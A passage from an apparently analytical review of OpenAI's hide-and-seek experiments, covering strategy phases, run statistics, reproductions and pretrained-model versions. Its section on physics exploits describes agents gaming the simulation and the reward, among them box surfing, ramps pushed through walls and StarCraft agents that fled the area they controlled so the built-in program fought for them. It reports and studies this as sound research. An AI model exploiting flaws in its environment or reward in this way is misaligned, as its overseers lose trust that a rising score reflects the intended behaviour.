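| 1/6 | 2.8% | a fort around the whole square, after about 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | 4.0% | the same, after about 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | 6.3% | a small fort that ignores the food |

If a sample is one step of the game, the standard run needed 31.7 billion steps to reach ramp defence. Enlarging the area by 44%, from the smallest square to the middle one, tripled the experience required, and the strategy was absent with the largest square. A small fort earns the full reward for hiding. To get the food as well, the hiders have to arrange the same eight boxes around a longer perimeter, and a single gap can lose them both rewards.

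These hiders built large forts in an environment without walls, whereas the lone hiders without walls in the randomisation experiments never got past two phases. The fort builders had less variety to learn from than the full-sized teams without walls, because the numbers of players and boxes were fixed, but they had two teammates each and plenty of long boxes. The comparison is loose because the reward was different, but it is another reason to think that the agents in the bare settings lacked teammates and materials as much as variety.

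### Trapping the seekers

The last variant gives no reward for hiding. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square whose sides are two thirds as long as the arena's. Each pellet a seeker collects gives every seeker +3 and the hiders −3. There are three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes, and each game lasts 200 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 100 steps, and the hiders can't move for the last 60. After the preparation phase, a hider that gets too close to the outer wall loses 1 point, which should keep the hiders near the pellets.

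After about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. A third hider followed at a distance, out of the way, and fetched a box once the other two had finished pushing. The researchers had designed the game to encourage forts and expected the hiders to enclose as much food as possible in one large fort. However, the food covers 44% of the arena, far more than seven boxes could enclose, whereas two elongated boxes are enough to close off a corner.

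They then varied the penalty for approaching the wall. The hiders trapped the seekers every time, but the details and the timing changed:

- Without any penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers.
- With the penalty only after the preparation phase, it took 70 billion, and the hiders got out before closing the trap.
- With the penalty throughout the game, it took 140 billion. The hiders stayed in the central area and used a long box to push the seekers towards the corner.

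A small change in the reward made a fourfold difference in when one strategy appeared. The order of events is probably the same in all three versions, but the penalty lowers the reward for early, clumsy attempts. A hider that loses points just for being near the wall has to learn to push with a box before it can learn how much reward trapping a seeker brings.

### Which effects are larger than chance

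Baker and colleagues report using three runs for the main plots of the six phases. They do not say how many they used for the experiments on batch size, randomisation, networks and rules, or for the alternative games, so some of these may have had only one run.

The standard set-up gives a rough idea of how much timing can vary without any deliberate change. Its two reported onsets for ramp use, about 100 million and 76.6 million episodes, differ by some 30%, and those for ramp defence differ by 20%. The 10% advantage of attention over pooling and the 16% delay with the masked critic are smaller than either of these differences, so neither is reliable evidence that the change affected timing. It is much harder to explain by chance the fourfold range with the wall penalty, the threefold difference between the two smaller food squares or, if the student report's figures are right, the speed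 of the quadrant map. The claims about individual locks and elongated boxes may be just as sound, but they can't be checked without numbers.

Walls have the best-supported effect on how many phases a run reaches. All three settings with walls reached six phases, and none of the four without them did. If walls made no difference, the three walled settings would take the top three places by chance in only one of 35 arrangements. The further drop from four phases to two when teams shrink to a single player depends on one row of the table. The masked critic and the small batches also cut the sequence short, but the researchers don't specify the budgets for those runs, so either change may have delayed ramp defence rather than prevented it.

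The changes in strategy are the easiest to accept from few runs, because each follows from what the game permits or rewards. Hiders can't lock the ramp in the quadrant map, so they take it indoors, and hiders who earn points from food have a reason to build around the food. The order of the phases is harder to judge. The researchers describe the first four phases in the usual sequence for the quadrant map and the fixed-food game, but for the seven randomisation settings they report only how many phases appeared, so their table would not show whether a run learned ramp use before fort building.

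## How the hide-and-seek agents exploited the physics

Some winning strategies in hide-and-seek were physics exploits, meaning they relied on things the simulation allowed but its designers had not intended. A strategy isn't an exploit just because it is surprising. The researchers did not expect hiders to protect food by walling the seekers into a corner, but the same plan would work with real boxes and real opponents who couldn't move.

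OpenAI ended its blog post with four clips of agents exploiting the physics. In two of them, hiders benefit by running away endlessly or by pushing ramps out of the arena. In the other two, seekers launch themselves upwards with a ramp or ride around on a box. Only the last, box surfing, became one of the six phases. The others still matter to the order of the phases, because an exploit can end the sequence early or replace a strategy that would otherwise have appeared.

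### Running away forever

In early versions of the game, the arena had no edge. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran away from the seekers, keeping the wall behind them as a screen (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

The strategy needs both the wall and the running. Distance alone doesn't hide anyone, because the rules set no limit on how far an agent can see. A wall standing still hides someone only until a seeker walks round it. With the head start, however, a hider can carry a heavy load and still stay in front. Suppose that a hider and a seeker start from the same spot and run in the same direction, each at a constant speed. The hider moves for all 240 steps of the game and the seeker only for the last 144. The seeker catches up before the end only if the hider's speed is below

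$$\frac{144}{240} = 60\%$$

of its own. The hider can therefore lose up to 40% of its speed to the weight of the wall and remain out of reach.

Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders "would always win" this way, but according to the caption, hiders learned to run off endlessly only in rare cases, and they carried a box. Both could be true if hiders discovered the strategy in few runs and seekers could not counter it in those runs. Training without a boundary would then have produced a long sequence of strategies in some runs and one that ended early in others, depending on chance.

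The designers put walls around the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case the agents got past the walls. A single 10-point penalty would hardly discourage a hider that can earn 144 points by staying out of sight, so either the penalty applies repeatedly while the agent is outside or the walls do more than the penalty to keep agents inside.

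After the arena was given a boundary, hiders still used portable screens in the experiments without interior walls. But a fleeing hider now eventually had to turn, and a seeker could cut the corner, so running away behind a screen, which had been unbeatable in an endless arena, became a mediocre defence.

### Pushing ramps through the wall

Hiders also learned to remove ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Benson also describes agents pushing ramps through the outside walls in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*.

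In its caption, OpenAI attributes the exploit to the contact physics, the part of the simulation that stops solid objects from passing through each other. A physics engine advances in small time steps, and at the end of a step two objects may overlap slightly. The engine then pushes them apart, but a hard enough shove can make it push in the wrong direction. For example, if a hider forces the edge of a ramp 6 centimetres into a hypothetical wall 10 centimetres thick, the shortest way out is through the remaining 4 centimetres. An engine that corrects overlaps by the shortest route would then push the ramp out the far side. Corners are especially difficult because two walls push on the ramp at once. This is a common failure in contact simulation and it fits the description, though OpenAI gives no detailed diagnosis.

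The penalty for leaving the arena applies only to agents, so a hider can stay inside and push the ramp out without being penalized.

Throwing out both ramps would be a better defence for the hiders than locking them at the edge, because a seeker can still climb a locked ramp and step from it onto a box. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so removing both ramps would also have prevented box surfing. Box surfing did appear in the published runs, so the hiders in those runs cannot have been removing both ramps in most games. Perhaps the angle was too hard to hit reliably, or the designers had repaired the corner. Dharna and colleagues explain how the designers stopped the endless running but mention no repair for the ramps.

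An analyst relying on object counts could easily miss this exploit, because a ramp leaving the arena moves during the preparation phase, and that movement is also the main sign of ramp defence. To tell the two apart, the analyst would have to record where the ramps end up or watch the games.

### Launching from a ramp

A seeker can launch itself upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to a caption that Tech Monitor and Packt Hub both repeat. Ordinarily, a seeker just climbs the ramp.

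The cause is less clear than for the other exploits. An agent can push itself only horizontally, and it can turn, but it has no control that lifts it. Any upward speed must therefore come from contact with something else. A sloping surface can provide it without any error in the simulation, as it does for a skateboarder. To rise one metre, a body needs an upward speed of

$$\sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times 1} \approx 4.4 \text{ metres per second}$$

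and to get this from a 45-degree slope it has to leave the slope at about 6.3 metres per second, the pace of a fast human runner. If the agents can move that quickly, the trick is simply a jump. If they are slower, the extra energy must come from somewhere, and the likeliest place is the engine's correction of an overlap between the ramp and the wall. The need for a particular angle, as with the ramps in the corner, also points to a contact error, and OpenAI shows the clip as an example of unintended behaviour. Still, the caption alone doesn't rule out a jump.

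### Surfing on a box

Once the hiders had locked both ramps at the edge of the arena, the seekers could not bring a ramp to the fort. They went to the ramp instead:

1. A seeker drags a loose box to one of the locked ramps and lets go.
2. It climbs the ramp and steps across onto the top of the box.
3. It grabs the box that it is standing on.
4. It pushes itself towards the fort, and the box moves with it.
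5. At the fort, it looks over the wall from the top of the box and can jump in.

Grabbing uses a weld, a constraint that holds two bodies at the distance and angle they had when the grab began. The range check measures only the agent's distance from the box, so an agent standing on top of the box is in range, just like one standing next to it.

The push is the unrealistic part. The simulator moves an agent by applying a force directly to its body, and it does so whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Call this force *F*, the mass of the rider *m* and the mass of the box *M*. The weld makes the two move as one body, and the floor resists with a friction force *f*. Their acceleration *a* follows from

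$$(m + M)\,a = F - f$$

If the rider and the box each had a mass of 50 kilograms, the push were 400 newtons and friction were 300 newtons, they would speed up by one metre per second every second.

A real rider could not do this. To get a forward push of *F*, the rider has to push backwards on the box with the same force, because every force comes with an equal and opposite one. The rider is holding on to the box, so the two pushes cancel:

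$$(m + M)\,a = F - F = 0$$

Floor friction doesn't appear because nothing is trying to slide. (People can shuffle a chair across a room while sitting on it, but they do it in jerks, by making the chair stick to the floor in one direction and slip in the other. They can't glide.)

On the ground, the same control looks realistic. Someone who walks forwards pushes the floor backwards, but the floor doesn't move, so a simulator can leave out the backward push without any visible effect. Dragging a box along the floor also looks right, because a real person's feet would be pushing against the ground. The first equation describes dragging as well, and in the simulator surfing is the same except that the agent is on top of the box.

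Surfing needs the grab as well as the push. Without the weld that the grab creates, only friction under the rider could pull the box along. If the box top and the floor are equally rough, with friction coefficient μ, that force can't exceed μ*mg*, where *m* is the rider's mass and *g* is the strength of gravity. Friction from the floor can resist with a larger force, up to μ(*m* + *M*)*g*, where *M* is the box's mass. The box would stay still and the rider would slide off.

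The designers could have stopped surfing by applying the opposite push to whatever the agent was standing on, or by preventing agents from grabbing a box beneath them. They left surfing in, and the hiders learned to defend against it by locking the boxes, since a seeker that grabs a locked box from above can't move either.

### Flaws in the rules, the controls and the contacts

Dharna and colleagues say that the seekers exploited "a bug in the physics simulator" when they surfed. They also quote Baker and colleagues' explanation, which traces surfing to the way the agents move, so the two accounts disagree mainly about the label. The label matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because MuJoCo correctly calculated how a body would move under the force it was given, but the designers had defined a force that has no counterpart in nature. A more accurate engine would not remove surfing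 if the agents kept the same controls, though another engine might well stop ramps from slipping through walls.

Sorted by cause, the four exploits look like this:

| Exploit | Team | What made it possible | Type of flaw | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running away forever | hiders | an arena without an edge | missing rule | added walls and a penalty |
| Pushing ramps out | hiders | contact between ramp and walls | error in contact simulation | no repair described |
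| Launching from a ramp | seekers | probably contact between ramp and wall | probably an error in contact simulation | no repair described |
| Box surfing | seekers | a push that needs no ground, plus grabbing from above | unrealistic control | left it in; it became the fifth phase |

Dharna and colleagues instead separate agents that exploit a badly chosen reward from agents that exploit weaknesses in the environment. They acknowledge that the endless running could go in either group, because the designers changed both the reward and the arena to stop it. Sorting by cause avoids that difficulty. Running away would be a sensible plan in a real endless field, so the designers had left out a rule but got the physics right.

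Researchers met the same problems long before hide-and-seek, when they bred simulated creatures by repeatedly selecting and varying the best performers. Karl Sims evolved block-shaped creatures to walk and swim, and warned in 1994 that evolution would exploit any error that let a creature gain energy from nothing. He also had to stop creatures from scoring well for speed by being tall and falling over. Like the missing edge of the arena, this breaks no law of physics. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many such stories in 2018, and Dharna and colleagues present their own collection as a sequel. In one story they retell, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. These creatures had no learning opponent that could develop a defence, so the exploit lasted until the researchers changed the test. In hide-and-seek an opponent can sometimes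 respond, as the hiders did by locking the boxes, and the exploit then becomes one more phase in the sequence.

### Why surfing came so late

The controls allowed agents to surf, or ride on a box, from the first game, but surfing began only after 380 million episodes. This was partly because seekers did not need to surf until hiders began locking the ramps away. Surfing also requires an unlocked box, and hiders in the fourth phase still left some unlocked because doing so had not yet lowered their reward.

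These conditions were in place after about 110 million episodes, less than a third of the way to surfing. They explain why surfing did not come before ramp defence, but not why it took another 270 million episodes. The difficulty of discovering it explains that delay better. As with ramp use, the reward comes only at the end of a long chain of actions, which here begins with dragging a box away from the hiders. The first successes probably began by accident, when a box lay next to a locked ramp and a seeker climbed the ramp as it had learned to do in the previous phase.

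OpenAI gives no onset times for the other exploits, but the same reasoning suggests when they would appear. Running away with a box requires only grabbing and moving, so hiders could learn it about as early as building forts, or earlier. Pushing ramps out of the arena helps hiders only once seekers have started using them. The launch becomes useful when there is a wall worth getting over. An exploit can therefore have prerequisites, like any other strategy.

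Whether surfing appeared in all three main runs is uncertain, because Baker and colleagues don't list the phases of each run and surfing barely shows in the object counts. Their other experiments are more informative. Agents with separate networks went through all six phases, as did agents in both of the simplified arenas that kept the random walls. Counting the standard game, seekers learned to surf in four set-ups. If each set-up had an even chance of producing surfing, all four would do so only one time in 16. Surfing is therefore unlikely to have been a one-off accident, provided that the researchers did not leave out similar runs that failed.

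### The published sequence comes from a repaired arena

The designers had already repaired the arena before the published runs. OpenAI acknowledges that the team learned many lessons on the way to its result, but the six phases describe only the last version of the game. All three main runs used that version, so comparing them is still fair. However, the repairs affect what we can conclude from the six phases about autocurricula in general.

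If the designers had kept the endless arena, agents in a run that discovered the exploit would have learned to chase and run, and then the hiders would have learned to run with a screen. The sequence would probably have ended there, after two phases, since ramps are little use against hiders in the open. If the designers had instead removed the endless arena and also corrected the way agents push themselves, box surfing would have been impossible and the hiders would have had no reason to lock spare boxes. The sequence would then probably have stopped at ramp defence, the fourth phase, instead of continuing to six.

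The designers also probably didn't choose which exploits to repair at random. They had good reason to remove an exploit that the other team couldn't counter, because it would end the game's usefulness as an experiment, while one that the other team could counter would make the game longer and more interesting to watch. Baker and colleagues end their paper by listing surfing among the unwanted behaviours, alongside hiders fleeing with boxes and agents profiting from inaccurate physics, yet they count surfing as a phase. A sequence of phases filtered in this way shows more back-and-forth between the teams than the first version of an arena would typically produce.

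Timing probably strengthened the filter, because a team that tests each new version of its arena for a day or two would repair the early exploits and never see the late ones. At the speed of the standard run, 25 million episodes take about six hours, so designers would notice on the first day any exploit that appears as early as fort building. Surfing takes four days to appear. These times agree with Benson's report that nearly 500 million games were over within five days, with about 4,000 running at a time.

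Reward is not a reliable warning either. Dharna and colleagues include Jakob Foerster's account of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which teams of agents fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The reward rose, and the researchers believed that training was going to plan until they looked at the games. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over their units and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this, so anyone who trained agents on the challenge afterwards used a repaired version too.

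A reader would need a record of the discarded versions to judge how far the order of phases depends on such repairs. It would have to include how many runs the designers made in each version, which exploits appeared, and after how many episodes. With that record, researchers could have learned something about chance as well as arena design from the endless running. If it appeared in, say, two runs out of ten, those two would be exceptions to the usual order that a researcher who saw only the repaired game would miss.

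## Hide-and-seek reproduced by other groups

Nearly all the evidence so far for a set order of phases comes from OpenAI's arena and training software. Other researchers have since trained agents on their own versions of the game, but only two of these projects stayed close enough to OpenAI's rules to allow a phase-by-phase comparison.

### The same game on faster software

The closest reproduction comes from Tsinghua University, where Zhiyu Mei, Wei Fu and colleagues built *SRL*, a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processors at once. They tested it on OpenAI's standard game, with the same environment, network and learning settings. None of the existing open-source systems they tried could handle batches of the size the game needs. Yi Wu, a member of the project, also co-authored OpenAI's paper, so the reproduction isn't fully independent, but the training software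 was new.

The agents went through chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence, in that order. The Tsinghua team timed only ramp defence. A version that ran the agents' networks on ordinary processors (CPUs) reached it up to three times faster than OpenAI's system, and a version that used graphics processors (GPUs) up to five times faster. If those factors apply to OpenAI's 34 hours, ramp defence took about 11 hours with CPUs and 7 with GPUs. Newer or more hardware may explain part of the speedup. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used, so the team could compare its results only with the published times and amounts of data.

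Faster hardware doesn't by itself explain why the agents also needed fewer games, most clearly in the GPU version. Mei and colleagues put this down partly to fresher data. In a large system, hundreds of simulators play games with copies of the network while a separate machine, the trainer, updates it. A game that arrives late shows what an older version of the network would do. Proximal policy optimisation, the learning algorithm, keeps track of the difference with a ratio:

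$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio is the probability that the current network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, divided by the probability when the game was played. If the action turned out well, the algorithm makes it more likely, but only until the ratio reaches a limit, often 1.2. For example, if a seeker grabbed a ramp when its network gave that action a probability of 10%, and the probability has since risen to 13%, the ratio is already 1.3, so this success no longer makes the action more likely. If the data had arrived immediately, the ratio would have been 1 and the success would have counted in full. Late data probably also hurts training in self-play because it shows opponents that no longer play that way.

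For each trainer, the GPU version has eight shared copies of the network to keep up to date, while the CPU version has 480, one per simulator. This may be why the GPU version needed the least experience, though the team ran no experiment to isolate the effect.

The team used five seeds per setting for its standard benchmarks but gives no number of runs for hide-and-seek. At least one run of each version must have reached ramp defence. The game and settings were the same, so those two runs can join OpenAI's three in the earlier calculation. Five matching runs raise the lower bound on the share of runs that follow the order from 37% to

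$$0.05^{1/5} \approx 55\%$$

This covers only the first four phases. It also assumes that both runs went through them in order, but the team describes the sequence only once, for the whole experiment.

### A map of double size

Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the playground but kept the game the same length. If they doubled its area, each side grew by about 41%, so hiders had to fetch boxes and ramps from further away in the same 96 steps of preparation. With the same computing power, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. OpenAI's small quadrant map had the opposite effect. Both results suggest that onset times depend heavily on how far apart things are.

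The team also doubled the number of processors and the batch size. This halved the time in the CPU version, which then used more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 high-end GPUs, but made hardly any difference in the GPU version. Mei and colleagues don't explain the contrast, and if each result comes from a single run, chance could account for part of it. Their curves for the large map show only how many ramps the hiders locked during preparation, so they give the timing of one phase but not the order of the others.

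### Starting games from chosen positions

In ordinary self-play, every game starts from the beginning, so agents rarely practise situations that arise only after several right moves. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) started most games from the middle. This was another Tsinghua project, and Yi Wu was again a co-author.

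Chen and colleagues first estimated how much a learner could reduce the play it needs by starting some games partway through, using a chain of ten rock-paper-scissors rounds. One player earns a reward only by winning every round, and the game ends as soon as it fails to win one. If both sides play at random, it wins all ten rounds once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 games on average, so a learner that always starts at round one almost never sees the reward. If the learner instead stores each round it reaches and can start later games there, it takes three attempts on average to get from one round to the next and reaches the tenth after about 27. It then learns the tenth round, uses what it has learned to judge the ninth, and works back to the first. Their estimates for these steps add up to fewer than 650 rounds of play.

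Hide-and-seek has no numbered rounds, so the method needs a rule for choosing which stored situations are worth practising. It gives each situation *s* a weight:

$$w(s) = \alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_i\!\left[ V_i^{\text{new}}(s) - V_i^{\text{old}}(s) \right] \right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_i\!\left[ V_i^{\text{new}}(s) \right]$$

Each *V* is one critic's prediction of the hiders' future reward, before or after an update, and α is a constant, set to 1 for hide-and-seek. The weight is high where the predictions are still changing or the critics disagree. If one critic moves from 10 to 16 and another from 12 to 20, the average change is 7 and the variance of the new predictions is 4, so the weight is 7² + 4 = 53. A situation that both critics have valued at 15 for some time has a weight of zero, and the agents stop practising it. The method starts 70% of games from stored situations and the rest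 in the normal way.

Chen and colleagues tested self-play with chosen starting positions on a version of the quadrant map with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and one doorway. Agents can lock the ramp, unlike in OpenAI's version, and they observe everything. A game lasts 80 steps. The agents went through the same four phases with half the experience that plain self-play needed.

The preferred starting positions changed during training. When the hiders were learning to build a fort, many games began with them already inside the room. When the seeker was learning to use the ramp, many games began with the seeker close to the room's walls. These starts shorten the series of right moves that an agent has to find by luck. Agents still can't skip a phase, because the method can only return to situations they have already reached.

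The timing relies on turning points in the hiders' reward. Chasing ends when the reward bottoms out at about −20, fort building when it peaks at about 30, ramp use when it has dipped to about 25, and ramp defence when it reaches 40. These boundaries leave little to the analyst's judgement, but they also build the order into the measurement. Any curve that falls, rises, dips and rises again would yield the four phases in the standard order, whatever the agents were doing. The dip for ramp use is only about 5 points deep. Chen and colleagues do show a sample game from each phase, which supports the labels. (Their appendix swaps the names of the last two phases when it explains the timing, but this is evidently a slip, since they describe ramp use as the earlier one everywhere else.)

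They don't state how many runs they made in hide-and-seek. In their other games they used three seeds, and the spread was sometimes large. For one football exercise, they measured how much a specially trained opponent could gain against the finished agents, so lower is better. Plain self-play scored 0.48 with a spread of 0.31, and their method scored 0.35 with a spread of 0.13, so the improvement was smaller than plain self-play's spread. The saving in hide-and-seek is more convincing because halving the experience is a larger change than the 20% to 30% difference between OpenAI's own figures for the same phase.

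In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether fort building is a prerequisite for ramp use. They trained a seeker alone, against a hider whose policy never changed, and gave it the goal of getting into a room without an opening. The seeker learned to use the ramp, helped by easy starting positions with the ramp already beside the wall. It needed a closed shelter, which the hiders have to create in the full game, but it didn't need an opponent that was learning to build. The experiment leaves open whether seekers would learn to use ramps if nobody ever closed a shelter.

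### Flying agents in Unity

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) report a much larger speed-up in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They built their game in the Unity game engine. By their count, chasing appeared after 1.6 million steps instead of 2 million, and shelters after 2.3 million instead of 25 million.

The comparison mixes steps with episodes, so subtracting one figure from the other gives a meaningless number. OpenAI's 25 million are episodes, and *AgentGarten* (2026), a later paper that compares its own agents with OpenAI's, also reports them that way. At 240 steps each, they come to 6 billion steps, so the Unity figure is about 2,600 times smaller, not 11 times. Kamal and colleagues also compare their batch of 3,072 steps with OpenAI's 64,000 and conclude that they needed about a twentieth as much, but OpenAI's 64,000 are chunks of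 ten steps, so the true ratio is about 1 to 208. They don't say where the 2 million for chasing comes from, and Baker and colleagues say only that this phase comes early in training.

A gap of 2,600 times suggests that the agents had an easier task, and the rules bear this out:

- The agents fly. Ramps would have been pointless, so the designers left them out and had the hiders block doors and windows instead, with one movable object for each opening.
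- Hiders earn a reward for closing a door or window. In OpenAI's game, they had to discover that closing a room helps.
- Hiders train on four levels of increasing difficulty, which the designers arranged in advance.
- The seekers trained against hiders that only ran away for their first 5.3 million steps, and only then met hiders that could shut themselves in.

The designers therefore largely set the order in this experiment, with chasing before shelter. In a comparison without the four levels, the hiders never got beyond running away in 3.3 million steps. Kamal and colleagues also count ramp use as achieved because the seekers learned to fly up or down through the windows, but doing so requires neither a tool nor a response to anything the hiders built.

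The Unity agents found flaws in the physics. Seekers sometimes passed through walls when they hit them at high speed, much as OpenAI's hiders pushed ramps through the edge of the arena, so such errors are evidently not limited to MuJoCo. Hiders also wedged themselves into corners of the boundary to avoid the penalty for colliding with a seeker.

### One learner against a scripted seeker

At about the same time as OpenAI, a group at Columbia University trained hiders that see the game through first-person images. In *Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019), only the hider learns. The seeker follows fixed rules. It heads for the hider when the hider is visible, then for the place where it last saw the hider, and otherwise patrols. Because the seeker's strategy never changes, there is no autocurriculum and there are no strategy phases to order. But the experiment does show how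 the best strategy depends on what the agents can do.

The standard hider moves at 2 units a second and the seeker at 1.5. The researchers changed the speed of some hiders, and gave some a small extra reward for each step out of the seeker's sight and a penalty for each step in view. They also tried seekers that patrol at random and maps with randomly placed obstacles. The table shows four of the seven variants. Hiders with untrained networks survived for about 40 steps.

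| Hider | Average steps survived, out of 1,000 | Games without capture | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 45% | turns away and runs |
| Slower (1 unit a second) | 73 | 1% | stays where an obstacle hides it |
| Faster | 526 | 34% | lets the seeker approach, then runs |
| Faster, with the extra reward | 406 | 33% | watches the seeker from behind |

The standard hider could outrun the seeker, so it had little reason to use the obstacles, while the slower hider had to rely on them. Hider speed could similarly change the sequence of phases in self-play, because hiders fast enough to escape would have less reason to build forts.

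The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could determine from a hider's internal activity whether the seeker could see the hider. The classifier was right 95% of the time for the standard-speed hider with the extra reward. For the faster hider with the same reward, it was right 63% of the time, barely better than the 60% for an untrained network. The fast hider had less need to track whether it was visible because it could usually get away.

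The Columbia team reports no repeated training runs. The 100 test games for each variant show how well one trained hider plays, but not how much a second hider trained the same way would differ. The faster hider escaped capture less often than the standard one, although extra speed should only help, which hints that the difference between runs could be considerable. The broad contrast between running and hiding is easy to believe because it follows from the rules, but the ranking of the individual variants is less certain.

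### Box surfing and surf defence

None of the reproductions described here reached the last two phases, and no published independent run is known to have done so. Retellings such as KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019) repeat OpenAI's own figure for when box surfing began. The evidence for both phases therefore comes from OpenAI's original runs and its variations on them.

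Most of the reproductions could not have reached box surfing or the defence against it. Flying agents have no need to ride a box. The Columbia arena has obstacles but nothing to drag. On the Tsinghua quadrant map, the only box is locked in the doorway. Chen, Xu and colleagues treat ramp defence on that map as an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

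The exception is *SRL*, which used OpenAI's full game. In OpenAI's runs, box surfing took about 2.9 times as much experience to appear as ramp defence. If the same ratio held in the faster GPU version, surfing would have appeared after about 20 hours. The team wanted to show that its software was fast, and reaching ramp defence was enough for that. The paper refers to OpenAI's "four stages" and does not mention the other two, so there is no sign that the team looked for surfing and failed to find it.

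Repeating the whole sequence also takes much less computing time now. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt OpenAI's game in Madrona, the simulator they describe in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*. It ran at over 1.9 million steps a second on a single GPU, about seven times the speed of OpenAI's standard run. Surf defence began after 458 million episodes, or about 110 billion steps, which Madrona could simulate in 16 hours. One GPU could simulate ten complete runs in just under a week, but training the networks would take additional time.

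Reproduction runs used to estimate how often seekers surf on boxes would have to include the unrealistic push that makes box surfing possible. Without it, the seekers would never surf, so the runs would not show how often they surf in the original.

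## Pretrained models in hide-and-seek and other contests

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had to learn from scratch that a box can block a doorway. A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text, and often images, before it plays the game. It can already explain what a shelter is and why someone outside one might want a ramp. When such models play against each other, the order in which their strategies appear may depend partly on their pretraining data.

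### Hide-and-seek from camera images

*AgentGarten*, a framework for building virtual worlds that the company MirroS and three Chinese universities presented in October 2026, includes a small version of hide-and-seek. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays both the single hider and the single seeker. The hider prepares the scene and then hands control to the seeker.

The agents see only first-person images, whereas the 2019 agents received the coordinates of objects. A physics simulator tracks where everything is, and a video model turns the bare geometry into a realistic view. To move around or handle an object, an agent writes a short Python program and then looks at the next images.

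The agents keep what they learn in playbooks, which are collections of short notes with one lesson per file, sometimes with code. The hider and the seeker have separate playbooks, both empty at the start. Each round has five games on varying layouts. After each round, each side reviews its own programs and pictures, works out what went wrong and adds notes for the next round.

By round 4, hiders were moving panels to block an entrance. By round 10, seekers were carrying a ramp to an inner wall and climbing over it. In one game, the seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. At five games a round, shelters took at most 20 games, compared with about 25 million episodes in 2019, and ramp crossings took at most 50 games, compared with about 100 million episodes.

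Dividing these figures would suggest that the pretrained agents learned to build shelters 1.25 million times faster and to use ramps 2 million times faster. The researchers warn that the figures reflect two different ways of learning "rather than a direct sample-efficiency ratio". The 2019 agents started with random networks but knew exact positions, while the pretrained agents started with general knowledge but had to work from pictures. In the abstract, the researchers are less careful and claim a "substantial gain in learning efficiency", comparing four rounds with millions. The warning is more reliable, because the count of 20 games excludes everything the model learned in pretraining, which nobody knows how to convert into episodes.

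### What one run shows about order

Shelters came before ramps, as in 2019, but this is weak evidence for a fixed order. Two strategies can appear in only two orders, so a random order would match half the time. The paper's table also describes the second milestone as using ramps to enter shelters, which requires shelters to exist already. Finally, there is only one recorded run. By the calculation used for OpenAI's three runs, one match rules out only the possibility that fewer than 5% of runs would follow this order.

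Turn-taking also rules out chasing, the first of the 2019 phases, if the hider can't act once the seeker starts. Ramp defence and box surfing aren't among the reported milestones. The hiders may never have reached ramp defence, or the run may have ended too soon. Surfing also needs controls that let an agent move a box while standing on it, and the paper doesn't specify whether the Python programs allow that.

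It is also unclear whether "by round 4" means that a behavior had appeared at least once, such as one blocked doorway in one game, or that it was common enough to count as a strategy phase. The researchers don't report how many of the five games in each round included a shelter or a ramp crossing.

Results in the framework's other worlds suggest that the timing could vary a lot between runs. The researchers used the same method for four more tasks, each with four rounds of one attempt. In one, an agent driving a wheel loader around a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. If progress in hide-and-seek is as uneven, shelters could easily appear in round 2 or round 7 of a second run.

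### Remembering or discovering

GPT-6 Astra may have read about the original experiment. The paper offers no direct evidence either way, but OpenAI's blog post describing six strategies and counterstrategies had been online since 2019, and magazines and websites had retold the story. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models that write programs to play against each other, makes a related point about a simpler contest. It contrasts the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat appear often in training data, with a game on a grid, for which the models have to devise new ways of coordinating.

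If the model already knew the strategies, the order in which they appeared could reflect how hard they were to carry out. Blocking a doorway takes one panel, while crossing a wall requires finding a ramp, dragging it to the right place, judging the distance from a picture and climbing. The researchers describe the agents' main difficulty as turning abstract knowledge into working actions, not discovering the concepts. Onset times therefore measure something different here than in 2019, when the wait for ramp use included the time the seekers needed to discover the idea by chance.

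The playbooks could show whether a player thought of a strategy before it could carry it out. If the seeker's notes after round 1 already recommend a ramp and the first successful crossing comes in round 10, the seeker had the idea first and took nine more rounds to learn the skill. If the notes mention ramps only after a hider has shut itself in, the contest probably prompted the idea. The instructions could also have prompted it, since even a neutral list of actions that included "climb ramp" would be a strong hint. The paper reproduces the task files for the four other worlds, but not the one for hide-and-seek.

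Changing the game would be a stronger test. For instance, researchers could make the ramps too slippery to climb and add another object that can be used to get over the wall. A model that relied on memory would keep trying the ramps, while one that learned from its games should switch to the new object.

### How prior knowledge could change the sequence

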